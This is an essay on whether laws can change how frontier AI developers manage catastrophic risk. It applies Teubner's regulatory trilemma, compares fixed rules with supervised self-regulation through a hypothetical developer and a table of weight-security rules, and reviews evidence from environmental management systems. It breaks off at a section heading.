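# Can legislation steer the internal safety processes of frontier AI developers?

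## Three ways a law can fail to change how a company manages risk

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Legislators usually identify them by the computing power used in training and the company's revenue. Because their models might help someone break into a power grid's computers or make a biological weapon, or might do damage that nobody asked for, the developers run internal programmes to test and restrain them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws about those programmes. Most of these laws require a company to test its models, report serious incidents and write down how it deals with catastrophic risk, but largely let the company decide which tests to run and what result would be bad enough to delay a launch.

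A legislature has reason to write the law that way because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model work for the companies that make them, as do the people who decide how to respond to the results. But a company can produce excellent documents about its safety work without changing the work.

In the 1980s Gunther Teubner, a German professor of private law, argued that a law aimed at a field that governs itself tends to go wrong in one of three ways: the field ignores the law, the law distorts the field, or the field captures the law. Legal scholars call this the regulatory trilemma. Teubner was thinking mostly about schools, welfare offices and contracts. How the trilemma might apply to an AI company depends on what the company does.

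### From threat model to monitoring

The details and terminology vary between developers, but the sequence is much the same. It starts with a threat model, a written account of how a catastrophe might come about with the AI model's help. For biological weapons, the account might describe a person with some laboratory training but no expertise in pathogens, list the steps between that person and a working weapon, and mark the steps where such people usually get stuck and good advice would matter. If the threat model is wrong, the developer will test for the wrong thing, however careful the tests.

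An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The cheapest kind is an exam with an answer key. A more expensive kind gives the model a long task with software tools, such as breaking into a practice network, and the most expensive kind compares people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. The results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, so testers need a version that doesn't refuse. A model that fails once may succeed on the fiftieth attempt, or with better software around it. It is therefore much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and a company that wants a low score can get it by ending the tests early.

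The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. Companies tend to state thresholds in words, such as "significant help to a novice", but evaluations produce scores, so somebody has to decide whether 62% on a virology exam amounts to significant help.

If it does, the safeguards have to be in place before the model is released. Some are meant to limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering conversations and checking who the customers are. Others protect the weights, the files of numbers that make up the model, from theft. If the model acts with little supervision, the developer also needs ways to monitor and stop it. The safeguards also need to be tested, usually by people the company pays to try to get around them.

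Executives use all this to decide whether to release the model, delay it or release it with restrictions. The safety framework, the document in which a developer explains how it identifies, tests for and limits catastrophic risks, normally specifies who makes that decision. The executives will also be thinking about rivals' upcoming launches, which the framework does not mention.

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, with staff using it to write code or run experiments. This internal deployment can begin well before release, and some models may never be released. After release, the developer watches for misuse, takes reports from outside researchers, and ought to repeat its evaluations when users discover how to get more out of the model. It should use what it learns to update its threat model.

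An outside official sees little of this beyond the framework, a summary of the test results, and the model itself once it is public. The company makes most of the judgements that matter (which threat to test for, how many attempts to allow, whether a result of 62% counts) before it writes the summary. The summary can omit these judgements and still contain no false statements.

### Why Teubner thought law misses its target

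Teubner's *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983) starts from a growing disenchantment with the regulatory state. Older "formal" law lays down general rules and lets people pursue their own ends within them. The welfare state added "substantive" law, which a government uses to reach a particular goal. Drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Teubner described modern society as a set of specialised systems, among them the economy, science, politics, education and law, each with its own standards of what counts as a good reason. He argued that substantive law runs into trouble because each system is now too complex internally for any other to control. A legislature that wants to direct one of them needs a model of how it works, and Teubner thought that such models soon require more knowledge than any legal system can acquire.

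A year later, Teubner (1984) made the point more radically in *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, a reply to a critic. He borrowed the term autopoiesis, or self-production, from biology, where it describes how a living thing keeps making its own parts. The part of the idea that matters for regulation, as Lourenço (2010) explains in *Autopoetic Social Systems Theory*, is that an organism's surroundings can disturb it but cannot instruct it, because its own structure determines how it responds. On Teubner's account, law is closed in a similar way. A court's decision is valid because it rests on a rule, and the rule is valid because courts decide by it. Facts from outside enter the law only after lawyers have turned them into legal facts.

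Colin Scott gives an example in *Regulation in the Age of Governance*. A parliament wants to stop some kind of conduct, so it attaches criminal penalties to a regulatory rule. The court then treats the rule as criminal law, which means the prosecutor must prove intent and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Those are good principles, but they often interfere with what the parliament was trying to do, even though the court has done its job properly by its own standards.

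The same sort of translation happens inside the company. Engineers treat a statutory duty to assess catastrophic risk as a task with a deadline, the finance department treats it as a cost, and the legal department treats it as exposure to lawsuits. Applying Teubner's idea to a single firm stretches it, because his systems are on the scale of the economy or science. But he took a step in that direction himself in 1983, when he proposed that the law of private organisations should build control structures inside corporations to make them sensitive to the harm they do outside.

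Teubner wanted lawyers to give up a model of straight-line causation, in which the legislature sets a goal, picks a legal programme to match, and the programme changes behaviour. He wrote that law can at most stimulate a process inside the system it regulates, and that nobody can control that process from outside. This is a strong claim, but the list of failures can be useful even to someone who doubts it.

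### What each failure consists of

Two of the three failures already appear in Teubner's 1983 article, in a passage on schools and welfare. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Teubner wrote that law in these fields either has no effect or works "at the price of destroying traditional patterns of social life". A few pages earlier, he hints at the third when he reports Luhmann's warning that a new fusion of law with science, morals and politics would wreck law's own way of reasoning and put nothing in its place. The full trilemma appears in Teubner's working paper *After Legal Instrumentalism?* (1984), which he republished in 1986 in a book he edited, *Dilemmas of Law in the Welfare State*. *Trilema regulatório*, an entry in the criminology wiki Krimpedia, quotes his definitions from the 1986 version.

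A law is ignored, in this sense, when its demands do not fit how the field sustains itself. Behaviour does not change, but the law also stays intact, so everything appears to be working. The statute is in force, companies submit their forms, and the agency publishes its annual report. Scott calls this failure "mutual indifference". Inside a company, it often takes the form of decoupling, a gap between the formal system shown to outsiders and what the company does from day to day. For example, a developer may have a risk committee with a charter and quarterly minutes, while two executives decide the launch date in conversation.

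A law distorts the field when it changes behaviour so forcefully that it damages the activity it was meant to improve. Teubner calls this the "over-legalization" of society and, in a passage quoted by Krimpedia, describes "disintegrating effects in the regulated field". Scott describes how this can happen gradually in a utility such as electricity. At first, the regulator and a few firms settle most things by negotiation, with the sector's needs in mind. Then new firms enter, the old understanding breaks down, and the parties bring in lawyers, first for the disputes and then for the drafting. Decisions begin to depend on general doctrines of contract and administrative law, which have little to do with supplying electricity. Something similar might happen in AI safety. Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour need to write down half-formed suspicions, but a company's lawyers will want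 fewer such memos once any of them could turn up in court. The company would then comply with the law more carefully but find out less about dangerous behaviour in its models.

In capture, the opposite failure, the regulated field carries on undisturbed and the law loses the ability to produce its own norms. Teubner called this the "over-socialization" of law. He wrote that either politics or the regulated field may capture the law, which then becomes "politicized", "economized" or, in the case of schools, "pedagogized".

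Laws can still succeed, because some areas of law fit well with the activities they govern. Scott reports Teubner's own example of contract law and market exchange, which developed alongside each other. More generally, Ubilla (2024) argues in *Legal Forms and Reflexive Legal Forms* that regulation works when both the law and the field can go on reproducing themselves in their own way, and that the trilemma arises when regulation oversteps that limit. Luhmann was more pessimistic than Teubner. According to Ubilla, he thought that using law to steer society was unrealistic and might overstrain the legal system, whose function is to keep expectations stable. Ubilla thinks the answer depends on the case, and that some legal forms may incorporate enough knowledge of a field to do better than others. That seems right, so individual cases are worth examining.

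### Capture without anyone being bought

Economists use the word "capture" more narrowly, for an agency that ends up serving the industry it oversees. They usually trace the idea to George Stigler's 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, which argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and designed and run mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although almost everyone who discusses the subject now does. An otherwise admiring anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses and cites the "acquired by the industry" line.

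In Stigler's account, an industry wants something from the state, such as a subsidy or a barrier against newcomers, and gets it. In Teubner's, a law can come under the control of the field it regulates without anyone seeking an advantage. For example, a statute might tell AI developers to follow best practice in testing when only a handful of companies have any practice at all. An official who wants to know what the statute requires has to look at what those companies do, so whatever they do becomes what the law demands. This can happen without lobbying, job offers to the official, or any other favours, and even if the companies dislike the law.

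In the chapters on particular laws, "capture" means that the parties a law regulates come to decide what it says or how it is applied. This is broader than Stigler's definition. It excludes Teubner's capture by politics, such as a government enforcing a safety rule only against companies it dislikes. That is a real danger, but a different one from a company assessing its own work.

### Blankenburg's objections

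Teubner was replying in 1984 to Erhard Blankenburg, an empirical sociologist of law. Blankenburg mainly criticised the remedy that Teubner drew from the diagnosis, "reflexive law", which shapes how an organisation decides and leaves the outcome to it. Teubner had argued that modern law was evolving towards this stage, but Blankenburg (1984), in *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, saw no such evolution. He wrote that German law had swung between formal rules and substantive standards more than once, and that Teubner had confused the law he hoped for with the law he observed. He also criticised Teubner for combining theories that answer different questions.

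Teubner had offered collective bargaining as an example of law that sets up a procedure and lets the parties settle the result. Blankenburg replied that workers built collective bargaining themselves, with strikes and boycotts that often broke the law, and that the legal procedures came later as an attempt to tame it. He also cited Britain's Industrial Relations Act, which the unions hated and whose procedures they boycotted until the government had to withdraw it. His third example was Germany's labour courts, which were supposed to prevent unjust dismissals. Most of their cases came from people who had already lost their jobs, and those people mostly received money.

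Yet Blankenburg found that in larger firms, the threat of a lawsuit in these same courts helped to enforce labour law, and companies wrote more detailed rules for themselves to stay out of court. So a law can miss its official goal and still change how a company works internally, though not necessarily for the better. He similarly observed that producers feared bad publicity from the German bodies that test consumer products far more than they feared losing a case. A law that makes companies publish information might work through the same fear, even if no court ever hears a case under it.

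His larger criticism was that procedural law adds to the existing rules and seldom replaces them. Agencies and committees use the discretion the legislature leaves them to write their own detailed rules, and people then find new ways round those rules. Even the bodies meant to bring outside criticism into an organisation may absorb it without changing anything, as critics of German school regulation complained. The same worry applies to a company's external advisory council.

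Teubner answered that by evolution he did not mean steady progress, and that he had never promised less law. He expected legalisation to continue, perhaps with a change in its quality. He argued that equating reflexive law with any law about procedure missed its aim, which was to find procedures suited to fields that nobody can steer directly. He added an analogy from cybernetics, in which two "black boxes" cannot see inside each other, but each can observe the other's inputs and outputs, and their dealings become predictable over time. The analogy describes a regulator watching a developer through several launches fairly well.

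He had a decent reply on the concept but a much weaker one on the evidence. The rejoinder never returns to the labour courts or the consumer bodies, and it doesn't answer the suggestion that procedural duties mostly lead to avoidance.

### What is left without the systems theory

Even Teubner called autopoiesis a "somewhat obscure theory" and said he was using it as a heuristic. Many readers have been more critical, and Lourenço collects their objections. Luhmann gave each system a two-valued code (legal or illegal for law, payment or non-payment for the economy), which oversimplifies how people in those fields communicate. Because the theory treats communications as the only elements of a system, it hides the institutions and people who communicate. It is also too abstract to apply easily to any particular practice, which is a serious defect for anyone who wants to know why one company delayed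 a model and another did not.

These three failures follow from ordinary facts about knowledge and incentives, and they do not depend on Luhmann's theory. A company that knows more than its inspector can satisfy the inspector without changing how it manages risk. Employees who are held accountable for a measured result will focus on the measure itself. Officials who cannot judge a test have to ask someone who can, and that person probably works in the industry.

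If systems are not closed, there is no deep reason why a law must fail in one of these three ways, and the list may be incomplete. For example, the trilemma does not cover a law that changes what a company does, leaves its research unharmed, and stays under public control, but targets the wrong danger.

### Three questions to put to a law

Teubner supplied no method for telling which failure has occurred in a given company. In 1983 he called his conclusion "merely hypothetical" and said it would have to survive strong empirical testing. The three questions that follow are this report's, not Teubner's or his critics', and let one check the trilemma against records.

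A law has not changed how a company manages risk if the company would have acted the same without it, however much it filed. Documents are poor evidence of change, especially since several developers published safety frameworks before any statute required one. Better evidence is something the company had not done before and that took money or time, such as delaying a launch, running a new kind of test, or letting a safety officer veto a decision. A law may also keep a company from dropping a good practice, but this effect shows only when competition or a shortage of cash gives the company a reason to drop it. Whether the law makes a difference can therefore change from one year to the next.

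A law can fail by making a company worse at finding and limiting dangers than it was before. Cost and delay do not count as damage on their own, since the legislature may have wanted slower testing. The signs of damage are that staff spend less time searching for problems and more time describing the search, that teams come to prefer tests with tidy results, or that people stop writing down their doubts. Companies have reason to complain of these effects whether or not they exist, so a complaint from a company's lobbyist is weak evidence, and one from its safety researchers is somewhat stronger.

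To judge whether industry has captured a law, one can ask who wrote the standard, who interprets it in a dispute, and whether anyone outside the industry can reject a company's reading and has ever done so. This test is hard to apply to laws that let companies choose their own measures, because companies supply much of the content of those laws by design. Advice from industry is not enough to show capture either, since a standard for testing AI models would probably be a bad one if no one from an AI company had looked at it. The law is still under public control if an outsider can find a company's choice inadequate and make that finding binding.

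Suppose a legislature requires every developer to run "an appropriate test" of whether a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, and to publish a summary before release. Halden, an invented developer, already gives each model a 300-question virology exam, which takes two days. It also runs a six-week trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, half of them with the model's help. In the first year, Halden complies by putting a new cover on the two reports and publishing a summary. It would have run both tests anyway, so the law has not changed how it tests its models.

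In the second year, a customer sues one of Halden's rivals over a misleading summary. Halden's lawyers notice that the company's trial of its models produces messy results that a court could read either way, while the exam produces one clean percentage. Halden drops the trial, so the law has changed the company's behaviour but left it knowing less about its models than before.

In the third year the regulator, which employs no virologists, asks the industry what test would be appropriate. Halden and two rivals draft guidance that names the exam, and the regulator adopts it. This is capture, and it entrenches the earlier distortion, because a newcomer that would rather run the trial gets no credit for doing so. The guidance changes nothing for the two rivals, which had only ever run the exam. The law has now failed in all three ways, though not in the same company at the same time.

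Suppose instead that the regulator hires four virologists in that third year. They reject the exam, arguing that models can pass it and still be of little use at a laboratory bench, and they ask for the trial. Halden objects but runs it, and finds that novices with the model finish twice as many tasks as novices without it. It delays the release by five weeks to build and test a filter. Halden has then done something it would not otherwise have done, it knows more than it did the year before, and a public official has decided what "appropriate" means.

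## Fixed rules or supervised self-regulation: the case for each

The legislature in the Halden example could have avoided the dispute by writing the six-week trial into the statute. Halden would then have had to keep running the trial, and the regulator could have enforced the duty without hiring virologists. But the statute would still have required that trial after someone invented a better one. Arguments about how to regulate frontier developers are mostly about this trade-off.

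### One duty written five ways

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by whether the state intervenes in a firm's planning, its actions, or their results, some of which affect people who are not its customers. The state can require a specific action, such as installing a particular filter on a chimney. It can also set a required result, such as a maximum amount of soot, and let the firm choose how to achieve it, a practice that *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces back to the Code of Hammurabi. Both are command-and-control regulation, in which the state punishes departures from the required action or result. Under management-based regulation, the state requires the firm to make and manage its own plan for reducing the soot.

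Protecting model weights is a good test case because theft undoes most other precautions. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that a thief can bypass the developer's protections and use the model for a fraction of the cost of training it. The table lists five hypothetical rules against such theft.

| What the law fixes | The rule | What an inspector checks |
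|---|---|---|
| The action | Encrypt the weights, require two named employees to approve each copy, and cap outgoing traffic so that copying the whole file takes thirty days | Settings and logs |
| The result | The weights must survive a six-week attempt at theft by hackers whom the state has approved | Whether the hackers got the file |
| Who takes part in the decision | The head of security may object to any release, and the board must answer in writing | The objection and the answer |
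| The planning | Work out who might steal the weights and how, choose measures, test them, keep records, revise the plan every year | The plan and the records |
| The planning, under supervision | The same plan, but a state office can reject it, and it binds the company once the office accepts it | Whether the plan is good enough and whether the company follows it |

The rule about the head of security is reflexive law in Teubner's sense. It changes whom the board must hear before it decides, but not the security measures themselves. Scott reports that Teubner described this kind of intervention as "control of self-regulation". Such a rule is easy to satisfy, since a board can hear the head of security without seriously considering the advice, write three paragraphs of reasons and release the model the same day.

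A planning duty covers more of a company's internal work. Food safety has a well-developed version called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). The US Department of Agriculture imposed it on meat and poultry plants in 1996 because its inspectors had been checking carcasses by sight and smell, which can't detect most dangerous microbes. A plant lists what could go wrong at each stage and finds the points where it can remove the hazard. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do when a check fails. An AI developer could protect its model weights the same way, by listing every place that holds a copy (the training cluster, the backups, the servers that answer customers) and setting a limit and a check for each.

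Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposed enforced self-regulation, in which a company writes its own rules and reports them to an agency that monitors and enforces them. Christine Parker's *The Open Corporation* (2002) developed the closely related idea of meta-regulation, in which the state supervises a company's own system of self-regulation. Parker hoped this would also make companies answer to outsiders. Coglianese and Nash's *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations* describes the government's role as directing organisations to regulate themselves while keeping the power to judge whether they do so adequately. The labels overlap, and Coglianese and Lazer treat several of them as names for roughly the same thing, but the most important question for a developer is whether an official can reject its plan.

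### Does frontier AI fit the conditions for a planning duty?

Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring a fixed action works where firms resemble one another and their technology changes slowly, since the state can then find one good method and require every firm to use it. Requiring a fixed result works where the state can measure the result cheaply. Planning duties make most sense where neither is true, because the firms then know much more than the state about what would help. The US workplace rule on hazardous chemicals, for example, covers more than 25,000 sites, from pharmaceutical factories to public wastewater plants, and accidents are too rare for the state to learn much about one site's precautions from its record.

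Frontier AI clearly meets the condition that results are hard to measure. Nobody can judge a developer's precautions against a biological attack by counting attacks. Even theft is hard to count, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Evaluations are an imperfect substitute because the developer has so much influence over the score.

It is less clear whether the firms differ enough. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for planning duties largely because no single set of fixed rules could cover all the uses of AI, which include steering cars, recommending videos and screening for cancer. That is right about AI as a whole, but a law on frontier developers covers a handful of companies that train similar networks on similar chips. The US Food and Drug Administration once remarked that no two juice processors use the same ingredients, technique and facilities,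 and frontier developers are probably more alike than that. But their technology changes quickly, which Coglianese and Lazer count as variety. Schuett and colleagues add that the best way to draw out a model's full abilities can differ between models, which gives a developer's own staff an advantage in testing its models.

The choice between fixed rules and supervised self-regulation may depend more on the duty than on the industry. Schuett and colleagues considered how specific the law could be about each of nine safety practices on a British government list. They would keep the duty to evaluate models abstract, because testing was still "more art than science". They would make duties to report information quite specific, because officials know roughly what they want to ask and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. The duty to secure model weights falls in between. Attacks specific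 to AI are poorly understood, but national security agencies know a great deal about protecting files from spies, and experts have written fairly prescriptive guidelines.

### Giving a company a reason to look

A planning duty helps only if the company seriously looks for problems and then fixes what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer model these as two decisions. Planning costs the company *Cp*. Carrying out the plan brings a net gain *M*, which may be negative. The company learns *M* only by planning, so it must decide whether to plan using the expected value, *E(M)*. Without penalties, it plans if *E(M)* is greater than *Cp*, and carries out the plan if *M* is positive. The state can add an expected penalty *P1* for not planning and another, *P2*, for planning but not carrying out the plan.

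Sometimes *M* is positive but planning looks too expensive in advance. The state then needs only *P1*, because once the firm has planned, it will act out of self-interest. For example, a developer might discover forty forgotten copies of its weights that it can delete for free. If *M* is negative, the firm will not carry out the plan unless *P2* is larger than the loss. Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most common case the firm would neither plan nor act without pressure, so the state has to enforce both.

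Enforcing only the second stage can backfire. Suppose, to adapt their figures, that a security review has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to the developer. Ignoring the cost of the review, its expected value is $100,000. Now add a 10% chance that the review finds a flaw the regulator will make the developer fix for $2 million. The expected value drops to minus $100,000, and the developer is better off skipping the review. By the same logic, a law that holds companies to whatever safety promises they choose to write gives them a reason to promise less.

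The state must also be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, and Coglianese and Lazer found that American food regulators often could not. The Food and Drug Administration inspected fish processors about once a year. In about half of these inspections, the production line the inspector had selected was not running, so the inspector read the paperwork instead. Three years into the scheme, most processors still had plans that broke the rules. The Department of Agriculture always had inspectors in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in its two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review all the plans.

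### Cosmetic compliance

If officials cannot tell a working compliance system from an imitation, a company can buy the imitation. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003), written after the Enron scandal, argued that American law was encouraging this. In many fields, the law reduced or removed a company's liability if it had an "effective" compliance programme, typically a code of conduct, some training and a complaints procedure. These are easy to copy, and a judge reviewing them after an offence has trouble telling whether they ever had any effect. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore reduce its liability with a programme that exists only for show, while an honest company has to buy much the same programme in case an employee misbehaves.

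The evidence Krawiec collected is suggestive but not strong. One researcher interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, who overwhelmingly reported that their employer's ethics code had not changed what they did. Krawiec found only three large studies of fuller compliance programmes, and none of them showed a deterrent effect. In one, companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeated safety violations. The researchers suspected the programmes were a cover, though companies already in trouble may be quicker to adopt them. Krawiec does not claim that all cooperative regulation fails, and she thinks most managers sincerely want to prevent violations.

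Decoupling doesn't require bad faith either. A developer's security team may sincerely require two people to approve every copy of the weights. Then a training run crashes at three in the morning, the second approver is asleep, and an engineer borrows a password. After a few months of this, people follow the rule only when an auditor is in the building.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a further step, which is worse for supervised self-regulation because it involves the courts. American anti-discrimination law prohibited employers from discriminating but left it unclear what compliance looked like. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies and grievance procedures. These became standard among respectable employers, and judges came to accept them as evidence of compliance, so the companies' own idea of compliance became the legal one.

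Krawiec's harassment cases are extreme examples of this. In 1998 the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had taken reasonable care. It never said that a written policy was enough, but some lower courts later treated it as enough. In *Madray v. Publix Supermarkets* (2000), an employee had complained informally to three managers. The appeal court held that these complaints did not mean the company knew about the harassment, because she had not used the channels named in its policy.

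A developer whose weights had been stolen could defend itself in a similar way, by producing its plan, its training records and an auditor's certificate. A judge with no background in computer security would find it much easier to confirm that these documents exist than to decide whether the measures they describe should have stopped a competent thief.

### The part played by sanctions

Much of Krawiec's evidence concerns programmes that companies adopted to earn leniency, without a regulator's prior approval. It is a good argument against giving companies credit merely for having a plan, but weaker evidence about a system in which an official tests the plan in advance and can reject it. Planning duties can also reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite a fall in foodborne illness after HACCP rules came in.

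Ayres and Braithwaite thought self-regulation needed enforcement behind it, which they pictured as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator advises and persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks civil or criminal penalties, and at the top it revokes the company's licence. They drew a second pyramid for the forms of regulation, with self-regulation at the base, followed by enforced self-regulation, command-and-control with discretionary punishment, and command-and-control with automatic punishment. A company that expects the regulator to escalate has a reason to cooperate early. Under this approach, a developer with a weak plan for protecting its model weights would first get advice, then a fine, and finally the fixed rule on encryption and traffic.

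A fine has to be large enough to make compliance worthwhile. If a protective measure costs $40 million and the regulator has a one in ten chance of noticing that it is missing, the fine must exceed $400 million before the developer has a financial reason to install it. A regulator can strengthen the deterrent with larger fines or better inspectors, and for a very rich company, better inspectors may be more practical.

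Scott doubts that many regulators control a whole enforcement pyramid. Legislatures write the rules, agencies inspect and courts punish, so nobody can guarantee that enforcement will escalate smoothly. He cites a study of workplace safety inspectors who used mild measures near the base on routine visits but responded to reports of injuries almost entirely with punishment. Applied to model weights, that pattern would mean mild measures until somebody stole the weights, and no penalty can undo the theft. The top of the pyramid is also a problem, because a regulator that can only write a letter or shut down a company's main product will rarely choose the shutdown.

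### What fixed rules do better

Under fixed rules, an inspector with the logs and a checklist can check in an afternoon whether a developer encrypts its weights and caps the traffic from its servers, without forming a view about how spies behave. Developers and judges both know what is required, so judges no longer need a company's own procedures as a guide to what the law means, which removes much of the problem Edelman found. Competitors have to take the same precautions, so a careful company loses less ground to a careless one. A security engineer who wants to delay a launch can cite a legal requirement, which is likely to carry more weight than her opinion.

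Fixed rules also limit what officials can do. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defends giving officials wide discretion over these companies, but only where supervision could achieve an aim that no other approach could, and the aim outweighs the risk of trusting public servants with that much power. A company that might lose its main product can reasonably expect to know the grounds in advance. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, accordingly calls for a "rules-based approach to controlling AI deployment", with a clearly defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting a model in the most serious cases. It also calls for independent checks that developers meet the standards.

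The usual complaint against fixed rules is that they go out of date, as the cap on outgoing traffic could. The legislature might set the cap so that copying the whole model file takes thirty days. Engineers then learn to store each number in the model with 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size with little loss of quality. A thief who compresses the file first can now copy it out in about a week, even though the server still complies with the cap. The developer has no legal reason to tighten the cap, and it has little reason to invent a better defence because it would have to keep paying for the old one.

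Companies can also obey the words of a rule and miss its purpose. Coglianese and Crum imagine a ban on the use of race as a variable in AI models. A model could still learn to discriminate through zip codes, and the ban might stop the developer from noticing.

A legislature can let an agency amend the rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for the thresholds that decide which developers a law covers, including the power to replace the measure itself as well as the number. This helps, but an agency that has to keep a technical rule current needs many of the same experts it would need to supervise a plan. Fixed rules reduce the need for expertise mainly where the right answer stays the same for years.

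### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Schuett and colleagues propose starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and moving towards rules as good practice settles and regulators learn. In the meantime they want close oversight, which might include requiring developers to submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and having some regulators work permanently in developers' offices. They list their assumptions and accept that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules. They also concede that one assumption, that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, could support either approach, because companies with bad incentives may interpret a principle to suit themselves but may also game a rule.

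Their most doubtful assumption is that regulators with limited expertise are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The meat inspectors could not judge the plans despite being on site every day, but they had thousands of plants to cover. There are only a few frontier developers, so a few dozen well-paid specialists could read every plan closely. Coglianese and Lazer note that Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance while the United States did not, apparently because the American agency was short of money. Advance approval would cost far less for a handful of AI companies, provided the state can recruit people those companies also want to hire.

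Coglianese and Crum are less hostile to fixed rules than their title suggests. For well-understood risks they accept them, such as a requirement that a chatbot respond to questions about self-harm with details of a crisis line. They also warn that without continuing oversight companies will "go through the motions". Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the law should cover the large developer as a company, with less emphasis on particular models or uses, because the government and the public would learn most about the risks this way. That approach suits a planning duty, since a company runs security and internal testing across all its models.

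The meat rules combined the two designs by requiring each plant to follow its own plan and also meet set limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. A law on model weights could likewise require every developer to use encryption and two-person approval, and leave the rest to each developer's own plan, which an official would have to accept. This looks better than either design alone, although some developers would probably treat the fixed requirements as all they had to do.

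### How each design is likely to fail

A rule that requires a fixed action should be hard for companies to ignore, because compliance is easy to check. It is more likely to distort their security work, with staff maintaining the required defence while thieves move on to another route. Industry can still capture such a rule, but only when officials draft or amend the text, and outsiders have some chance of noticing.

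Developers can easily ignore a fixed result if nobody can measure it. If the state measures it with a test, they will prepare for the test. For example, a company that knows when the six weeks of hacking begin can cancel leave for its security team and relax afterwards. Regulatory capture would probably happen through the choice of hackers.

Requiring a company to make plans or hear objections, without any official review, is the design most likely to leave its behaviour unchanged. A company may also look less hard for problems if it fears a court will read its plan, and judges may eventually accept the industry's usual plan as the legal standard.

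Supervision should change companies' behaviour the most, provided that the supervisors are competent and can punish violations. Its main danger is regulatory capture, because officials learn the subject from the companies, may work beside them, and make judgements that few outsiders can check. An office that never rejects a plan may have been captured, but companies may also be writing better plans because they expect strict review.

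## Environmental management systems: what happened when companies wrote their own plans

Factories have worked under most of these designs since the early 1990s. The US government requires factories to report their toxic releases and publishes the figures, so researchers could check whether the planning affected emissions.

An environmental management system is a set of procedures by which a company finds out how it harms the environment, decides what to do, and checks whether it did so. Managers start with a written policy, in which they usually promise to obey the law and pollute less. They list the ways the plant affects its surroundings and set targets, each with a deadline and a person responsible. Staff carry out the plan, auditors check their work, and senior managers review the results and set new targets. In a paint factory, for example, managers might discover that most of the lost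 solvent evaporates while workers clean the mixing tanks, and fit lids to the tanks. If auditors find six months later that the night shift leaves the lids off, senior managers would decide at the review how to respond.

### Certificates, registers and laws

The best-known version is ISO 14001, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. According to Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), a plant must review its environmental practices, carry out an action plan, name the people responsible, and have a way to correct problems. Setting up the system and paying for an outside audit cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant, and a certified plant needs a new audit every year.

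Auditors certify a plant's management system rather than its results, so a plant can keep its certificate without showing that it breaks the law less often than before. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, cite Jerry Speir's warning that ISO 14001 "guarantees no particular level of performance" and gives the public nothing to judge a plant by. According to *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020), the vast majority of facilities that adopt all or part of an environmental management system never seek outside certification.

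The European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS) is also voluntary and uses much the same cycle, but it has stricter requirements. A registered site has to show that it complies with environmental law and publish a statement of its environmental performance, which an accredited verifier checks. A public authority can remove a site from the register. A neighbour of the paint factory could read in the statement how much solvent the factory lost last year, which an ISO 14001 certificate would not show.

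Other schemes make planning compulsory. In the early 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that required factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts law, for instance, made managers write a plan but didn't set emission limits or require particular equipment. Private bodies can compel planning too. Ford told its suppliers to get ISO 14001 certificates, and the American chemical industry's trade association required its members to join its Responsible Care programme.

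### Who volunteers

Comparisons of certified and uncertified plants have a selection problem. If well-run companies are more likely to volunteer, they will look better even when the scheme does nothing. The bias can also go the other way, since a company with a bad record has the most to gain from a respectable label.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary programme called 33/50, named after its targets for the percentage cuts in companies' releases of certain chemicals. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found in 1999 that releases of these chemicals fell significantly after companies joined, and they credited the programme. But Vidovic and Khanna (2011) concluded that the fall had causes unrelated to taking part. The improvements among members of the EPA's Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers also can't all be credited to the programme. About 300 firms joined and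 could show large improvements since 1992, but Jason Scott Johnston, whose study Coglianese and Nash summarise, found that many of these came before the programme began in 1998.

A researcher can deal with selection by modelling the decision to join and correcting for it, or by comparing each company with its own past. Studying a law that gives companies no choice is better still, although the reasons lawmakers passed it may also bias the results.

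### Responsible Care

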